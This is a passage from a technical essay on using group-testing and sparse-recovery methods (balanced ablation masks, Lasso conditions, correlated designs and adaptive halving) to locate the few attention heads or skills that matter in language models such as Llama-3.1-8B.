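An independent design needs more masks than one with equal coverage, mainly to reach the few parts that it rarely or never switches off. COMP fails to clear an inactive part if every mask that switches it off also switches off an active part. For a part that is off in c masks, the probability of this is about hᶜ, where h is the chance that a mask switches off an active part. When each mask switches off 2% of the heads, h is 0.096. With a coverage of three, the probability is then 0.0009, so about one of the 1,019 inactive heads stays uncleared. If the 150 masks were drawn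 independently, about 66 heads would stay uncleared, most of them because no mask switches them off.

The 23% figure compares each design at its own best q. Sparse masks gain much more from balancing, because a part with low coverage is more likely to have none. The table uses the same approximation to estimate how many masks COMP needs to find five active heads among 1,024.

| q | Minimum, yes/no | COMP, balanced | COMP, independent | Saving from balancing |
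|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 44 | 77 | 107 | 28% |
| 5% | 56 | 93 | 179 | 48% |
| 2% | 95 | 148 | 383 | 61% |
| 1% | 153 | 230 | 729 | 68% |

At 1%, independent masks save less than a third of the probes of a one-at-a-time search, while balanced masks save more than three quarters. These figures assume correct yes/no readings, so they don't apply directly to the Lasso and noisy accuracies. In the published comparison, balanced masks also did better than random ones. Balancing also helps when readings are noisy. The estimated effect of a head that is off in one mask has twice the error of one that is off in four, so with independent masks, many of the largest false effects would come from heads that are rarely switched off.

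A simple way to balance masks is to shuffle the list of heads and cut it into equal blocks, using each block as a mask. With q at 2%, each shuffle gives 50 masks of 20 or 21 heads. Three shuffles give 150 masks of nearly equal size, with every head off exactly three times. According to *Performance Bounds for Group Testing With Doubly-Regular Designs* (2022), earlier work based on heuristics from statistical physics suggested that DD needs the same number of tests when both coverage and test size are fixed as when only coverage is fixed. For language models, equal sizes also reduce the spread in the readings. Independent masks at 2% switch off 20 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5, which would add a spread of about 5 points at 1.2 points per head.

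### Choosing q and M

The best q for a skill depends on how many heads the model can lose before it stops performing that skill. A short pilot can measure this by switching off random sets of, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads, with ten sets of each size, and recording the accuracy on questions that test the skill. Results from another skill are a poor substitute, since Bair and colleagues chose a q of 1% for code and 5% for rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B.

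The searcher should find the universal heads before the pilot and leave them on throughout. The known ones are all in the first two layers, so testing the 64 heads in those layers of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would probably be enough.

In the largest usable mask, losses should still grow roughly in proportion to the number of heads off, and the remaining accuracy has to be high enough for an important head to show its full effect. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, estimated accuracy is 54% with 20 heads off, so switching off the strongest head can still lower it by the full 28 points. With 51 heads off, only about 17% is left, which is too little for a 28-point drop. Allowing one standard deviation for the variation between masks puts the limit at about 30 heads, or a q of 3%.

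The pilot also measures the noise. The spread in accuracy between masks of the same size is the σ that the search will face, and it already includes the errors from the questions and from the other heads. Rewritten in terms of coverage, the earlier condition for finding a head with effect x among 1,024 is

c ≈ 13.9 × (σ/x)² / (1 − q),

and the number of masks is M = c/q. The table uses the earlier estimate of 12.3 points for σ on GSM8K at 2%.

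| Smallest effect to find | Coverage, rounded up | Masks at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 3 | 150 |
| 20 points | 6 | 300 |
| 15 points | 10 | 500 |
| 10 points | 22 | 1,100 |

As before, raising the chance of success from two in three to 95% takes 80% more masks. Coverage should be at least three in any case, to avoid duplicate columns.

Raising q as far as possible brings little benefit, because a larger mask covers more heads but each additional head adds noise. By the formula, finding a 28-point head takes about 150 masks at a q of 1%, 140 at 2% and 135 at 5%. At 1%, however, 150 masks give a coverage of only 1.5, and a coverage of three takes 300. At 5%, the accuracy is too close to zero for the formula to hold. A q of 2 or 3% avoids both problems.

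For Llama-3.1-8B, this plan takes 64 runs to look for universal heads, 50 for the pilot and 150 to 250 for the search. The total is at most 364, compared with 1,024 for a full pass and at least 900 for Bair and colleagues' tuning grid. The plan is based on calculations and a single published control with random heads, so the first shuffle should also serve as a test. If many of its 50 masks reduce accuracy almost to zero, the searcher should halve q and double M, which keeps the coverage the same.

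## Tests that cannot be drawn at random

The Lasso's threshold of 75 probes applies when the searcher can draw the design at random, but sometimes the design already exists. A researcher who wants to know which features make questions hard for a model may have only an existing benchmark. Each question is then a probe, and its row in the design records which features are present. Features occur together in natural text (a word problem set in a shop usually involves money), so their columns are correlated. Ablation can be restricted too. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads share keys and values in groups of four, so an intervention on one set of keys and values affects four heads at once. Chaabouni and Gamarnik also distinguish applications in which researchers design the measurements from those in which they cannot, such as regression on existing data.

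Two features that are present in exactly the same questions have identical columns, so no number of questions can separate their effects. If the columns are similar, with correlation r, deciding which of the two features is active takes about 1/(1 − r) times as many probes as it would with uncorrelated columns, which is ten times as many at r = 0.9 and a hundred times at r = 0.99.

Larger groups of columns can be inseparable even if no two are alike. Suppose every question in a benchmark is in English, French or German. The three language columns then add up to 1 in every row, which matches the Lasso's baseline, so the readings can show how the languages' effects differ but not the effect of any one language.

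### Coherence, restricted isometry and irrepresentability

Coherence is the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, between any two columns of the design. If the coherence is μ and

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

linear programming recovers every possible set of k active parts from exact readings. Checking this is easy, because it involves only pairs of columns.

The restricted isometry property looks at larger groups of columns. After scaling all columns to length 1, a design has this property of order s, with constant δ, if every list of effects x with at most s nonzero entries satisfies

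(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In other words, no s parts can have effects that nearly cancel out in every probe. A search for k parts needs the property of order 2k, because two candidate lists of k effects can differ in 2k places. If δ is below 1, two different lists never give the same readings. If it is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, linear programming finds the right list from exact readings, according to Candès and Wakin's survey, and noise causes an error at most proportional to its own size. Gaussian designs very probably have the property once M reaches the order of k log(N/k).

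Restricted isometry, unlike coherence, is nearly impossible to check on a given design. For k = 5 and 1,024 parts, the searcher would have to examine about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten columns, and the general problem is NP-hard. Testing a sample of sets can disprove the property but not establish it. With noisy readings, the guarantee also limits only the size of the error in the estimated effects. Dossal and colleagues stress that these estimates can be close to the true effects while the list of nonzero effects is wrong.

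The irrepresentability condition directly concerns the Lasso's support. To score an inactive part, one regresses its column on the columns of the active parts and adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of those that belong to active parts with negative effects. The score is the absolute value of the sum, and the condition requires every inactive part to score below 1. A stricter version adds the absolute values of the coefficients, so it covers every combination of signs. If the condition holds with some margin, the Lasso finds the support once there are enough probes, the active effects are large enough and λ is suitable. If some score exceeds 1, the Lasso fails. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, proved that incoherence of this type is both sufficient and necessary for the Lasso.

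The scores are quick to calculate for a given support, but the searcher doesn't know the true support. With k = 2, a computer can calculate them for every pair. For larger k, the practical choice is to calculate them for the estimated support after the search. A score near or above 1 is then a reason to distrust the result.

The condition also applies to the masks that Bair and colleagues used for GSM8K, a set of 100 balanced masks in which each head is off twice. An inactive head scores exactly 1 if both of the masks that turn it off also turn off an active head, and no two active heads share a mask. With five active heads, about nine inactive heads would score 1 this way, which may be another reason for the low recall.

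### Why coherence asks for k² probes

Coherence measures only the most correlated pair of columns, so a guarantee based on it must hold even if every other pair is equally correlated. In the worst case, an inactive column has correlation μ with each of the k active columns, and these correlations add up to kμ. Keeping this total below one half requires μ to be below about 1/(2k). But if a design has N columns of M entries each, one per probe, and N is much larger than M, its coherence is at least about 1/√M. The guarantee therefore needs at least about 4k² probes.

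Random designs have a somewhat higher coherence, about 2√(ln N / M), so the requirement rises to 4(2k − 1)² ln N. For N = 100,000, this requirement compares with the Lasso's actual threshold as follows.

| Active parts | Lasso threshold, independent Gaussian design | Probes before coherence guarantees recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 241 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 482 | 70,000 |

The actual threshold is lower because the correlations in a random design have random signs and largely cancel. The sum of k of them is about √k times as large as a typical one, rather than k times. The number of probes needed grows with the square of this sum, so it is proportional to k, with a factor of log N because there are so many inactive columns. Dossal and colleagues call the coherence-based limits on k overly pessimistic. Low coherence is therefore reassuring, but the search can still succeed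 when coherence is high.

### A failure that more probes cannot repair

Suppose that features 1 and 2 are active and uncorrelated, and that the inactive feature 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Both active features change the readings by 1 in the same direction, and all columns have variance 1. Regressing column 3 on the two active columns gives coefficients of 0.6 each, so feature 3 scores 1.2 and the condition fails.

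The Lasso goes wrong because feature 3 can partly replace features 1 and 2 with a smaller penalty. Lowering the estimates for features 1 and 2 by 0.6t each and raising the estimate for feature 3 by t reduces the penalty by 1.2λt − λt = 0.2λt. The misfit rises by only 0.14t², which is less than the reduction in the penalty if t is small enough. The Lasso therefore gives feature 3 a nonzero effect for every positive λ. This calculation assumes unlimited probes without noise, so collecting more readings of the same kind doesn't help.

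The effect of the mistake depends on λ. With unlimited probes and λ below 0.7, the Lasso's estimates are 1 − 1.43λ for each active feature and 0.71λ for feature 3. If λ is 0.1, these are 0.86 and 0.07, and a searcher who keeps the two largest estimates gets the right answer. When λ is above 0.47, feature 3 has the largest estimate, and from 0.7 to 1.2 it is the only feature selected. Noisy searches with few probes are most at risk of choosing feature 3, because they need a large λ to suppress chance matches. Orthogonal matching pursuit fails at the first step, because column 3 matches the readings with a strength of 1.2, while each active column matches them with a strength of only 1.

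Exhaustive search avoids this problem because the true pair explains exact readings completely, whereas any pair that includes feature 3 leaves unexplained at least 44% of the variance that one active feature causes. The readings therefore contain enough information to identify the true pair, and the Lasso misses it because of its penalty.

If the two active effects had opposite signs, the coefficients would cancel, feature 3 would score 0, and the Lasso would not mistake it for an active feature. But in a search for heads or features that all lower accuracy, the signs are usually the same.

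Such correlations can easily occur in a benchmark. Suppose half the questions involve percentages and half involve money, independently of each other, and a question is set in a shop exactly when it involves both. The shop feature then has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the others and scores 1.15. If percentages and money both make questions harder, the Lasso will also wrongly select the shop feature.

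### Thresholds for correlated designs

Wainwright also worked out how many probes the Lasso needs when the entries in a row are Gaussian but correlated. Let Σ be the table of correlations between parts. Three numbers describe it:

- ε is the margin in the irrepresentability condition, or 1 minus the highest score under the strict version.
- C_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of a row's entries can have if the squared weights add up to 1.
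- C_min is the smallest such variance when the sum includes only active parts.

As N and k grow, the Lasso succeeds if M > 2θᵤk ln(N − k) + k + 1 by some fixed percentage and fails if M is a fixed percentage below the same expression with θₗ in place of θᵤ, where

θᵤ = C_max / (ε²C_min) and

θₗ = (√C_max − √(C_max − 1/C_max))² / (C_max(2 − ε)²).

When the entries are independent, both equal 1, which gives the familiar threshold. Correlation makes them differ. Halving the margin ε quadruples the upper threshold, and active columns that resemble each other raise it further by lowering C_min. When the margin reaches zero, which happens before the score reaches 1.2, there is no upper threshold.

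Wainwright's simulations include parts arranged in a chain, in which neighbours have correlation ρ, parts two steps apart have ρ², and so on. For this chain, with N = 1,024 and k = 5, the formulas give:

| ρ | Highest possible score | Failure below | Success above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 15 | 167 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 8 | 418 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 7 | 1,188 |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, the guarantee requires more probes than there are parts. The range is so wide mainly because the upper threshold is calculated as if every inactive part had the highest possible score. In the chain, only an inactive part with active neighbours on both sides has that score. If the active parts are far apart, nearly all the inactive ones have scores close to 0, and the true threshold is probably still near 75.

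Correlation can even reduce the number of probes needed. An intermediate step in Wainwright's proof implies that if the active parts are correlated only with each other, the number k in front of the logarithm becomes bᵀΣ_S⁻¹b, where Σ_S is the part of Σ that belongs to the active parts and b lists the signs of their effects. For five active parts with pairwise correlations of 0.2 and effects of the same sign, this is 2.8 instead of 5, and the threshold falls from 75 probes to 45. If two of the five effects have the opposite sign, the threshold rises to 91. A single measure of how correlated the design is therefore can't predict how many probes a search needs, because that also depends on the pattern of correlations and the signs of the effects.

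### Designs that follow a rule

A design doesn't have to be fully random to work well. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose columns are all uncorrelated. The three masks in the earlier example with eight parts are rows of such a table, with −1 for "off". Choosing M rows of a large Hadamard matrix at random gives a design with the restricted isometry property if M is on the order of k log N, times a few more logarithmic factors. The same is true of Fourier matrices, whose rows are waves of different frequencies and which Candès and Tao's 2006 paper covered. These designs take little memory to store and are quick to compute with. But every Hadamard row except one trivial one switches off half the parts, which is too many for a search by ablation.

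For sparse masks, simple arithmetic works better. Number the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the 32 heads in each, from 0 to 31, take the prime number 37, and put head j of layer i in mask

(j + a × i) mod 37,

where "mod 37" means the remainder after division by 37. For a = 1, this distributes the heads over 37 masks. Repeating it with a = 2, 3 and 4 gives 148 masks in total. Each head is off in exactly four of them, and each mask switches off between 27 and 32 heads, about 3% of the total, with no more than one in any layer.

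Two different heads never share more than one mask. If they shared one for two values of a, their layer numbers would differ by a multiple of 37, so they would be in the same layer, where different heads never share a mask. This rules out the duplicate columns that random masks with low coverage produce. It also guarantees that, with three active heads, correct yes/no readings clear every inactive head, because at most three of its four masks can include an active head.

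Extending this guarantee to five active heads takes six values of a, or 222 masks. Random masks need fewer if the searcher accepts a small risk of failure, because they don't have to work for every possible set of active heads. The rule's main advantages are that anyone can reproduce the design and that it can't turn out badly by chance.

### Repairing a correlated design

When the design already exists, its table of correlations is a natural first check because it requires no further runs of the model. Pairwise correlations reveal duplicates but can miss problems that involve three columns. In the failure above, no correlation exceeded 0.6. Calculating the irrepresentability scores for every pair of features that could be active finds such cases. With 1,024 features, that is about half a billion scores, which a computer can handle.

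The best repair is to add prompts that break the correlation. Suppose the benchmark with shops has 400 questions, 100 for each combination of percentages and money. Adding 100 questions about interest on loans, which involve percentages and money but no shop, lowers the shop feature's score from 1.15 to 0.70. Adding 100 questions about counting goods on a shop's shelves, which involve neither percentages nor money, lowers it to 0.29. Adding more ordinary questions would not have this effect, however many were added. The new questions should resemble the old ones in length and difficulty, or they will introduce a correlation of their own.

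Some parts remain inseparable, such as heads that the software can only switch off in blocks. The searcher should then treat and report each block as a single part. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocks of four reduce the number of candidates from 1,024 to 256. If the search finds an active block, the searcher can conclude only that at least one of its four heads matters, or that several matter together. Merging nearly identical columns also helps, because a fit that keeps them separate can divide their joint effect almost arbitrarily, and neither share may be large enough to make the list.

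Changing the recovery method comes last because no method can supply information that the readings lack. It helps when the Lasso itself causes the failure. With more probes than parts, ordinary least squares solves the example with features 1, 2 and 3, although the correlations increase the variance of its estimate for feature 3 by a factor of 3.6. With fewer probes, exhaustive search is still possible for up to about five active parts.

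Dossal and colleagues mention the adaptive Lasso, which runs the Lasso twice and uses the first estimates to set a separate penalty for each part in the second run. In the example, a λ of 0.2 gives first estimates of 0.71 for the two active features and 0.14 for feature 3. Using the inverses of these estimates as penalties gives 1.4, 1.4 and 7. Replacing 0.6 of each active effect with one unit of feature 3 now removes 1.7 from the total penalty and adds 7, so feature 3 drops out. But the first run has to be roughly right. With a λ above 0.44 in this example, the second run would repeat the mistake.

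Preconditioning transforms the readings and the design before the fit to make the design's columns less alike. But it also amplifies the noise in combinations of features that varied little. In the example, making the three columns fully uncorrelated would multiply the noise in the weakest combination by 2.6.

None of these methods solves every correlated design quickly. Wainwright notes that finding the sparsest fit is NP-hard in general, but that result concerns the worst designs, and a particular benchmark may be much easier. The evidence from the overlap gap property concerns designs with independent entries, so it doesn't show how much harder correlation makes a typical search.

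Deleting entries from the design until the correlations look small does not solve the problem, because the readings still come from the original design. Chaabouni and Gamarnik studied such deletion as a way to save computing time. When a small fraction ψ of the entries remains and the active parts are a fixed share of all parts, their guarantee requires on the order of N/ψ² probes, far more than the N probes needed to test each part once.

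### Skills inferred from benchmark questions

Educational testing has long dealt with fixed designs. An examiner has a pupil's answers to a fixed set of questions and wants to know which skills the pupil lacks. The design is the Q-matrix, a table of zeros and ones that records which skills each question requires. In the DINA model, a standard choice, a pupil with every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and a pupil who lacks any of them answers correctly only by guessing. This is the yes/no model, with the missing skills as the active parts and a wrong answer as a "yes".

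In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied the DINA model to the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They grouped the questions by the similarity of their texts and solutions to get 28 skills and a first version of the Q-matrix. Their method then revised the matrix and estimated each model's skills from the answers. Nobody knows the true skills of these models, so the researchers tested recovery on simulated answers. The table shows how often the method recovered a simulated model's entire list of skills when there were 3,000 simulated models and the first version of the Q-matrix was moderately informative.

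| Skills | Questions | 30% slips and guesses | 20% slips and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 96% | 100% |
| 15 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 61% | 98% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 94% | 100% |

The 61% figure is low because small chances of error add up across skills. The method classified 98.2% of individual skills correctly, and at that rate the probability of getting all 30 right is about 58%. Doubling both the skills and the questions leaves the result almost unchanged, at 96% and 94%. In this simulation, the number of questions therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of skills, as in a search that tests one part at a time. This is probably because half the questions require a single skill and none requires more than three. The lower bound from counting alone is far smaller. Thirty unknown skills amount to at most 30 bits, so if 30% of the yes/no readings are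 flipped, the bound is about 250 questions.

The theorem that Liu and colleagues cite to support their method requires enough questions that test each skill alone. It also requires every combination of skills to occur among the models. With 28 skills there are 268 million combinations, so 2,765 models can't include them all. The simulations didn't include them all either and still worked well, which suggests that this requirement is stricter than necessary.

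Single-skill questions are often scarce in real tests. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) examines a well-known test of subtracting fractions, with 20 questions and eight skills, and finds only three questions that require a single skill. The paper's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this test, though the skills may still be separable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. By contrast, a grammar test with 28 questions and three skills has at least three single-skill questions for each skill. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) applies a similar check, rejecting any proposed Q-matrix that tests a skill with fewer than three questions.

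*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, estimated how well 3,811 models had mastered 100 skills from their answers to 9,523 questions in five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills that each question requires, and a clustering method merged its 13,276 different descriptions into 100. Human judges accepted 84% of a sample of the resulting assignments, so roughly a sixth of the entries in this Q-matrix may be wrong. Retraining the system hardly changed the estimates, which had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. Every run used the same Q-matrix, however, so this agreement does not show that the estimates are correct. On questions kept out of training, a model's estimated skills had an average correlation of 0.73 with its actual accuracy on those skills.

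The same study shows that a large benchmark can add little to a design. MATH and IFEval, a test of following instructions, together cover 87 of the 100 skills. Adding GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, brings the total to 98, and the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard then add only one more. But 13 skills occur only in IFEval, so no number of questions from the other four benchmarks would measure them.

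Other researchers work with whole benchmark scores and let the data define the skills. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reduced the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks to eight factors, such as understanding long documents. The data determine these factors only up to rotation, meaning that many other sets of eight, made by mixing the original ones, fit the scores equally well. Maimon and colleagues therefore chose one set using a further rule that favours factors involving few benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four skills and ties each to one benchmark, for instance mathematics to MATH. This gives the skills a definite meaning and allows them to be correlated.

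None of these works tests a sparse-recovery threshold by fixing a small number k of active skills and measuring how the chance of finding them changes with the number of questions. Arda and colleagues come closest on real data, with 200 models new to their system. They estimated each model's skills from a limited number of answers and compared the result with an estimate from all 7,618 available answers. With 100 randomly chosen answers, the average correlation between the two was 0.45. The average error in predicted benchmark scores was 9.5 points with no answers, 6.1 with 100, 4.9 with 500 and 4.2 with all of them. A hundred answers can therefore predict a model's overall scores fairly well while leaving most of its individual skills uncertain.

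## Choosing each probe from the last result

In a search by ablation, the searcher can use each reading to decide which heads to switch off next. If the readings are correct, this adaptive search finds the support with certainty and needs no Lasso or linear programming. It takes longer when probes could have run in parallel, and a single wrong reading can mislead the searcher.

### Halving

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 heads is active and that the model can lose any number of heads. The first probe switches off 512 of them. If the score drops, the active head is one of those 512. If it doesn't, the active head is in the other half. Each later probe switches off half of the remaining candidates, so after ten probes only one head is left. Fixed masks based on binary labels also take ten probes, so waiting for each result doesn't reduce the number of probes here.

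Aldridge and colleagues describe a way to find several active heads by repeating the halving. The searcher switches off all the candidates together to check that at least one is active, and then halves until one active head remains. That head is left on while the search repeats with the others. The search ends when switching off all remaining candidates has no effect. Finding five heads among 1,024 this way can take 56 probes.

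The early probes of each repetition reveal almost nothing, because a group of several hundred heads almost always includes an active one. It is better to divide the heads into k groups first and search each group separately. With five groups of about 205 heads, the search takes at most 50 probes, wherever the active heads are, compared with the counting bound of 44. Hwang's refined version never needs more than about k probes above the bound, and Allemann later reduced the excess to about 0.255k for large k.

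The fixed designs that come equally close to the bound have a small risk of failure. A fixed design that never fails needs at least on the order of k² probes, unless testing every part once takes fewer.

### Groups of twenty

A language model can't lose 205 heads, let alone 512. If Llama-3.1-8B tolerates losing about 20 heads at a time, the searcher can divide its 1,024 heads into 52 groups of 19 or 20 and switch off each group once. If the five active heads are in different groups, five of these probes return "yes". Halving then finds the active head in each of those groups with at most five more probes, because 20 candidates shrink to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The search therefore takes at most 52 + 5 × 5 = 77 probes.

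Fixed masks this small need at least 95 yes/no probes to find five heads reliably. The adaptive search needs fewer because, after the first round, every probe switches off about half of a group that contains an active head, so "yes" and "no" are about equally likely.

The 77 probes take six rounds, one for the groups and five for the halving. Probes within a round can run in parallel, but each round must wait for the previous one. With one machine, the number of probes matters most. With enough machines to run 150 masks at once, a single batch finishes in about a sixth of the time, although it takes nearly twice as much computing.

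Using the binary labels from the earlier eight-part example reduces the six rounds to two. Each head in a positive group gets a five-digit label, and the five masks based on those labels can run at once. This works only if the group has a single active head. Also running the opposite of each mask shows whether there are more.

| Search for five active heads among 1,024 | Probes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
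| Balanced masks at 2%, read with COMP | 148 | 1 |
| Groups of 14, then every head in the positive groups | 144 | 2 |
| Groups of 20, then label masks | 77 | 2 |
| Groups of 20, then label masks and their opposites | 102 | 2 |
| Groups of 20, then halving | 77 | 6 |
| Groups of 20, then halving and a check of the leftovers | 82 | 7 |

The second row is Dorfman's scheme with the best group size, which is about √(N/k). From the third row on, the counts are for active heads in five different groups. If the groups are random, the chance of this is about 83%. When two active heads share a group, halving finds one and may miss the other. The check in the last row prevents this by switching off the rest of each positive group once one active head in it is known. With this check, the search still takes at most 82 probes when heads share a group, but it takes more rounds. The design based on remainders,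 which switches off up to 32 heads at a time, needs 222 masks for the same certainty.

### One wrong reading

If each reading has an 11% chance of being flipped, the search for one head has only a 31% chance of getting all ten readings right. An error in the first probe discards the half that contains the active head. The other nine probes then test only inactive heads, and the search still returns one of them. In a Lasso fit to a fixed batch, by contrast, the other readings can outweigh a bad one.

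The simplest fix is to run each probe several times and take the majority result. Three runs reduce the error rate from 11% to 3.4%, five to 1.1% and seven to 0.4%. With seven runs at every step, the search takes 70 probes and succeeds 96% of the time. A final probe that switches off only the selected head and uses many questions would reveal most of the remaining failures.

Another method gives every head a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities after each reading. It never rules out a head completely, so later readings can correct an early mistake.

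Repeating a probe reduces only the errors that change from one run to the next. Each repeat therefore needs new questions, and even then the effect of the other heads in the group remains. On GSM8K, these heads and the questions together produce a spread of about 12 points in the score of a typical group of 20. If the cut-off is 14 points below the typical group's score, about 13% of first-round readings will be wrong in a search for a head worth 28 points. The searcher would have a 13% chance of missing that head and would pursue about six groups needlessly.

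The cut-off should be lower in the first round because a false alarm adds only a few probes, while a miss can't be corrected later. A cut-off of 8 points reduces the risk of a miss to about 5% but doubles the number of false alarms to twelve. Shuffling the heads into 52 new groups and averaging each head's two readings also reduces the risk to about 5%. Errors are less likely in later steps because smaller groups contain fewer other heads. By the same estimate, the error rate is 6% with ten heads switched off and 2% with five.

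### What waiting gains when readings flip

Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, showed that two rounds are enough for most of the benefit. The first round uses ordinary random masks and returns a list of k parts, of which a small fraction may be wrong. The second round corrects the list in two ways at once. It tests each listed part alone several times and keeps those with a majority of "yes" readings, and it uses further group tests to look for active parts that the list missed. For a flip rate of ρ, the total is about

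k log₂(N/k) / (1 − H(ρ)) + k ln k / (½ ln(1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)))).

The first term is the bound for any search, and the second accounts for the repeated individual tests. The first round has to compare all possible supports. A fast alternative evaluates each part separately, but this increases the first term by 44% (a factor of 1/ln 2). The table gives the results for N = 1,024 and k = 5, alongside Chen and Scarlett's thresholds for balanced masks.

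| Flipped readings | Bound for every search | Balanced masks, one round | Two rounds | Two rounds, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 53 | 47 | 65 |
| 11% | 77 | 133 | 94 | 128 |

At 11% noise, the second round reduces the number of probes by almost a third. The fast two-round method needs about as many probes as balanced masks do with an exhaustive search. All of these figures are for the limit of large N, and the individual tests in particular need more probes than the formula gives. At 11% noise, the formula gives 17 individual tests, or three to four for each of the five heads. Even five per head would leave a risk of about 5% that the majority result is wrong for at least one head.

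Scarlett also proved that any adaptive search with noise needs at least on the order of k log k tests. When there are many active parts, a few are bound to get several wrong results, so every part needs enough tests to outweigh those errors. A search that is allowed to misidentify a small share of the parts doesn't need these extra tests, but then adaptivity saves few or no tests.

### Numerical readings

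*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that, with additive readings, concentrating on promising parts does not in general give a far better result than a random design. Many people had expected it to, because a random design directs most of its effort at inactive parts.

In their model, each probe has a fixed total strength, which the searcher can spread over all N parts or concentrate on a few. Their proof also works for masks that switch off at most g heads. If every active head has effect x and the noise is σ, the expected number of errors in the estimated support, counting both missed and wrongly included heads, is at least

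k × (1 − (x/2σ) × √(gM/N)),

however cleverly the searcher chooses the masks. For this to reach zero, M must be at least (4N/g) × (σ/x)². With 20 heads off and an error of 4.1 points from the questions, finding 3-point heads therefore takes at least 380 masks. The earlier estimate for random masks was 1,300, so adaptivity can save at most a factor of about 3.5 here. In general, the possible saving is proportional to log N. For 28-point heads, the bound is only about four masks, which leaves plenty of room for halving to help.

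Arias-Castro and colleagues also simulated a search for one active part among 512. One method, halving, used half of the probes on the first split, a quarter on the second, and so on. The first split needs the most repeats because each probe's strength is spread over all 512 parts. Halving could detect slightly weaker effects than a random design could.

Adaptivity helped much more with measuring the effect after locating it. Another simulation used 64 of 128 probes to find the active part and the other 64 to measure it. When the effect was large enough to find reliably, the measurement was about as accurate as 64 probes could give with the location known from the start. Anyone who wants to report how much each head matters should therefore reserve some probes to test the selected heads individually.

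Adaptivity can also help a search that tests heads one at a time. According to *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012), a method by Haupt, Castro and Nowak provably improves on the best fixed method. Their method moves effort away from parts that already look inactive. For example, the searcher could test all 1,024 heads on 25 questions each, keep the 256 with the lowest scores, and test those on 100 more each. This takes 51,200 answers, half as many as testing every head on 100 questions, and the risk of dropping a 28-point head in the first step is about 1%.

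### Splitting in a simulated fly

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) ran an adaptive group search on a network whose important parts were already known. The network is a 4,604-neuron simulation of fruit fly walking, based on a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The search always keeps the 144 motor neurons and the one neuron that receives the stimulus, which leaves 4,459 candidates. Earlier researchers had found that the simulated fly could still produce a walking rhythm with only three of these candidates, for a total of 148 neurons.

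The search first tries removing all the candidates. If the rhythm disappears, it divides them into parts and tries removing each part. If the rhythm survives without a part, the search discards that whole part after a single evaluation. Otherwise, it divides the part again.

Mahdavi and colleagues ran it with seven random seeds and a limit of 400 evaluations. Five runs reached 148 neurons, in 66 to 97 evaluations. The counting bound for finding three neurons among 4,459 is 34 evaluations, and testing each candidate once would take 4,459. Three of these five runs found exactly the published circuit, and the other two replaced one of its neurons with another that performs part of the same function. The remaining two runs stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons with most of their evaluations unused, so a higher limit would not have helped. The alternative method, which removes bundles of neurons of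 various sizes, still had 221 neurons after 400 evaluations, including the three necessary ones and 73 that made no difference.

Mahdavi and colleagues decline to claim that the method needs only on the order of k log N evaluations, although the successful runs were fast. That bound requires that the test be monotone, so that removing more neurons never restores the rhythm, and that every removal that destroys the rhythm includes a necessary neuron. Their test violates both conditions, because some removals improve the score, and removing two neurons can destroy the rhythm even when removing either one alone does not.

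They also tried a version that saves rounds by testing all the pieces of a failed part at once and applying the successful removals together. It reached 148 neurons in only one of four runs. On the fly's whole nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, a similar version did worse than the bundle method at every tolerance, though it had only 250 evaluations compared with the bundle method's 1,200.

The result is encouraging for adaptive searches, but it doesn't apply directly to language models. The simulated fly keeps walking without 97% of its neurons, so the search can discard thousands of them at a time. A search in a language model has to start with small groups, so it uses most of its probes in the first round.

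### Layers, blocks and heads

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared grouped searches with other methods in Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. They looked for important neurons and parts of attention heads by activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. They treated each component at each token as a separate candidate. On a 1,024-token prompt, a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion candidates among its neurons alone, far too many to test individually.

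One grouped method patches fixed blocks of candidates and then tests the members individually, starting with the blocks that had the largest effects. Larger blocks take fewer probes at first but leave more members to test. A second method nests the blocks inside larger ones, as in repeated splitting. Both methods assume that effects roughly add up.

The grouped methods were more efficient than testing candidates in random order, but attribution patching (AtP) was much better than either. This gradient method, whose edge version Méloux and colleagues studied, estimates the effects of all candidates from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The searcher then tests the candidates individually, starting with the highest estimates. This is also a two-stage adaptive search, but its first stage uses gradients instead of masks. AtP requires a smooth score, such as the probability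 of the correct next token. Accuracy on long written answers has no useful gradient, so a search based on it still requires ablation. Gradients can also miss important candidates, for instance when a head's attention is so concentrated on one token that small changes have almost no effect.

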